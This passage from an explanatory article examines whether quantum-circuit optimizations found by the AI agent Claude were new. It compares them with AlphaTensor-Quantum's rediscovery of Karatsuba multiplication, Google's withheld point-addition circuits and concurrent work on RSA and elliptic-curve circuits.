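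On circuits for multiplication in binary fields, AlphaTensor-Quantum arrived at a method similar to one that Anatoly Karatsuba discovered in 1960. To multiply two-bit elements, write them as a₁z + a₀ and b₁z + b₀. The direct method computes four products, a₁b₁, a₁b₀, a₀b₁ and a₀b₀. But the result needs the middle two only as a sum, and

a₁b₀ + a₀b₁ = (a₁ + a₀)(b₁ + b₀) − a₁b₁ − a₀b₀

Three products are therefore enough. In a binary field, the additions and subtractions are XORs and take no Toffoli gates, so the circuit needs three Toffoli gates instead of four. Repeatedly splitting longer elements in half increases the saving. For 8-bit elements, the count falls from 64 products to 27.

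AlphaTensor-Quantum also started from an older circuit for adding two n-bit numbers and reduced its Toffoli count to about n, matching Gidney's hand-made design. Its designers had built in a rule for grouping T gates into Toffoli gates, which helped the search reach this count.

AlphaTensor-Quantum worked on arrays of numbers and was not trained on papers about Karatsuba's method, so its result shows that a search can rediscover a good human idea independently. Claude was trained on large amounts of text, which may have included the original DQI paper and the documentation of libsecp256k1. It may have chosen Berlekamp–Massey by working out that a fixed number of rounds would help, or by recalling that someone had already used the algorithm in DQI. Starting the search from a blank program does not show which of these happened.

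For branch recovery, the failed first rules point towards derivation, but Antipov gives no comparable account of how Claude came to choose Berlekamp–Massey.

### Ideas that nobody had published

Even a thorough literature search can miss earlier work, because some groups keep their circuits secret. In March 2026, for example, Google withheld its two point-addition circuits because they could help an attacker.

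Schrottenloher later independently found an optimization that Google had withheld. His design, published in June, comes close to the qubit and gate counts of Google's lower-gate version. Anyone who checked the optimization against published papers in June would have judged it new, although Google already had it.

Others could have had Claude's ideas earlier without publishing them. For example, Google's zero-knowledge proof does not reveal whether its circuits contain some form of branch recovery. A literature search can show that an idea is old, but it can't show that an idea is new, because it misses unpublished work.

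Khattar and colleagues' competition could provide some evidence about the decoder. Once they release their best decoder, if it matches the digital fingerprint from 22 October, that will prove Google had it by then. But even if that decoder resembles Claude's, the fingerprint will not show which came first, because Gu and colleagues posted their paper a week earlier, on 15 October.

Several groups now use AI agents on the same problems, which makes simultaneous discoveries more likely. Ivezic described a small point-addition circuit from ECDSA.Fail one day before Claude's result appeared. The ideas matched more closely in research on breaking RSA. One approach splits the calculation into remainders modulo about twenty thousand small primes, and Gidney's version uses a separate table look-up for each prime. Li and colleagues let up to 24 primes share each look-up. Sharma and Lau, working separately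 at about the same time, let up to eight share one.

Sharing the look-ups is simple but has a large effect. Together with several other changes, it brought Li and colleagues' design to 978 million Toffoli gates and 2,433 qubits. The product of the gate and qubit counts is 70% lower than the best value for Gidney's design.

### What other researchers have concluded

As of early December 2026, no outside circuit designer appears to have published a judgment on which of Claude's ideas are new. That includes Gidney, Schrottenloher and the inventors of DQI, whose work makes them well placed to judge.

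Crichigno and Flammia cite the paper as concurrent work and write that Gu and colleagues "report" circuits with fewer Toffoli gates and qubits for seven of eight tasks. They agree that AI-designed circuits can be trusted when an ordinary computer can check them, but they do not assess the individual ideas.

Li and colleagues go slightly further, writing that Gu and colleagues "showed" that an automated search can improve separate quantum routines, including modular inversion and decoders. They also use Gu and colleagues' file format for circuits. Sharma and Lau modelled their search for a derivative-pricing circuit on the same work. This suggests that other researchers find the method useful. None of the three applications involves inverting a number modulo a 256-bit prime, so none tests the branch-recovery formula.

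After Schrottenloher published his adaptation of record-and-replay arithmetic, ECDSA.Fail participants built their best circuits on it. If they did the same with Claude's recovery formula, that would be strong evidence that specialists found it useful. To establish whether the formula was new, someone who knows the earlier circuits would still need to compare them with it.
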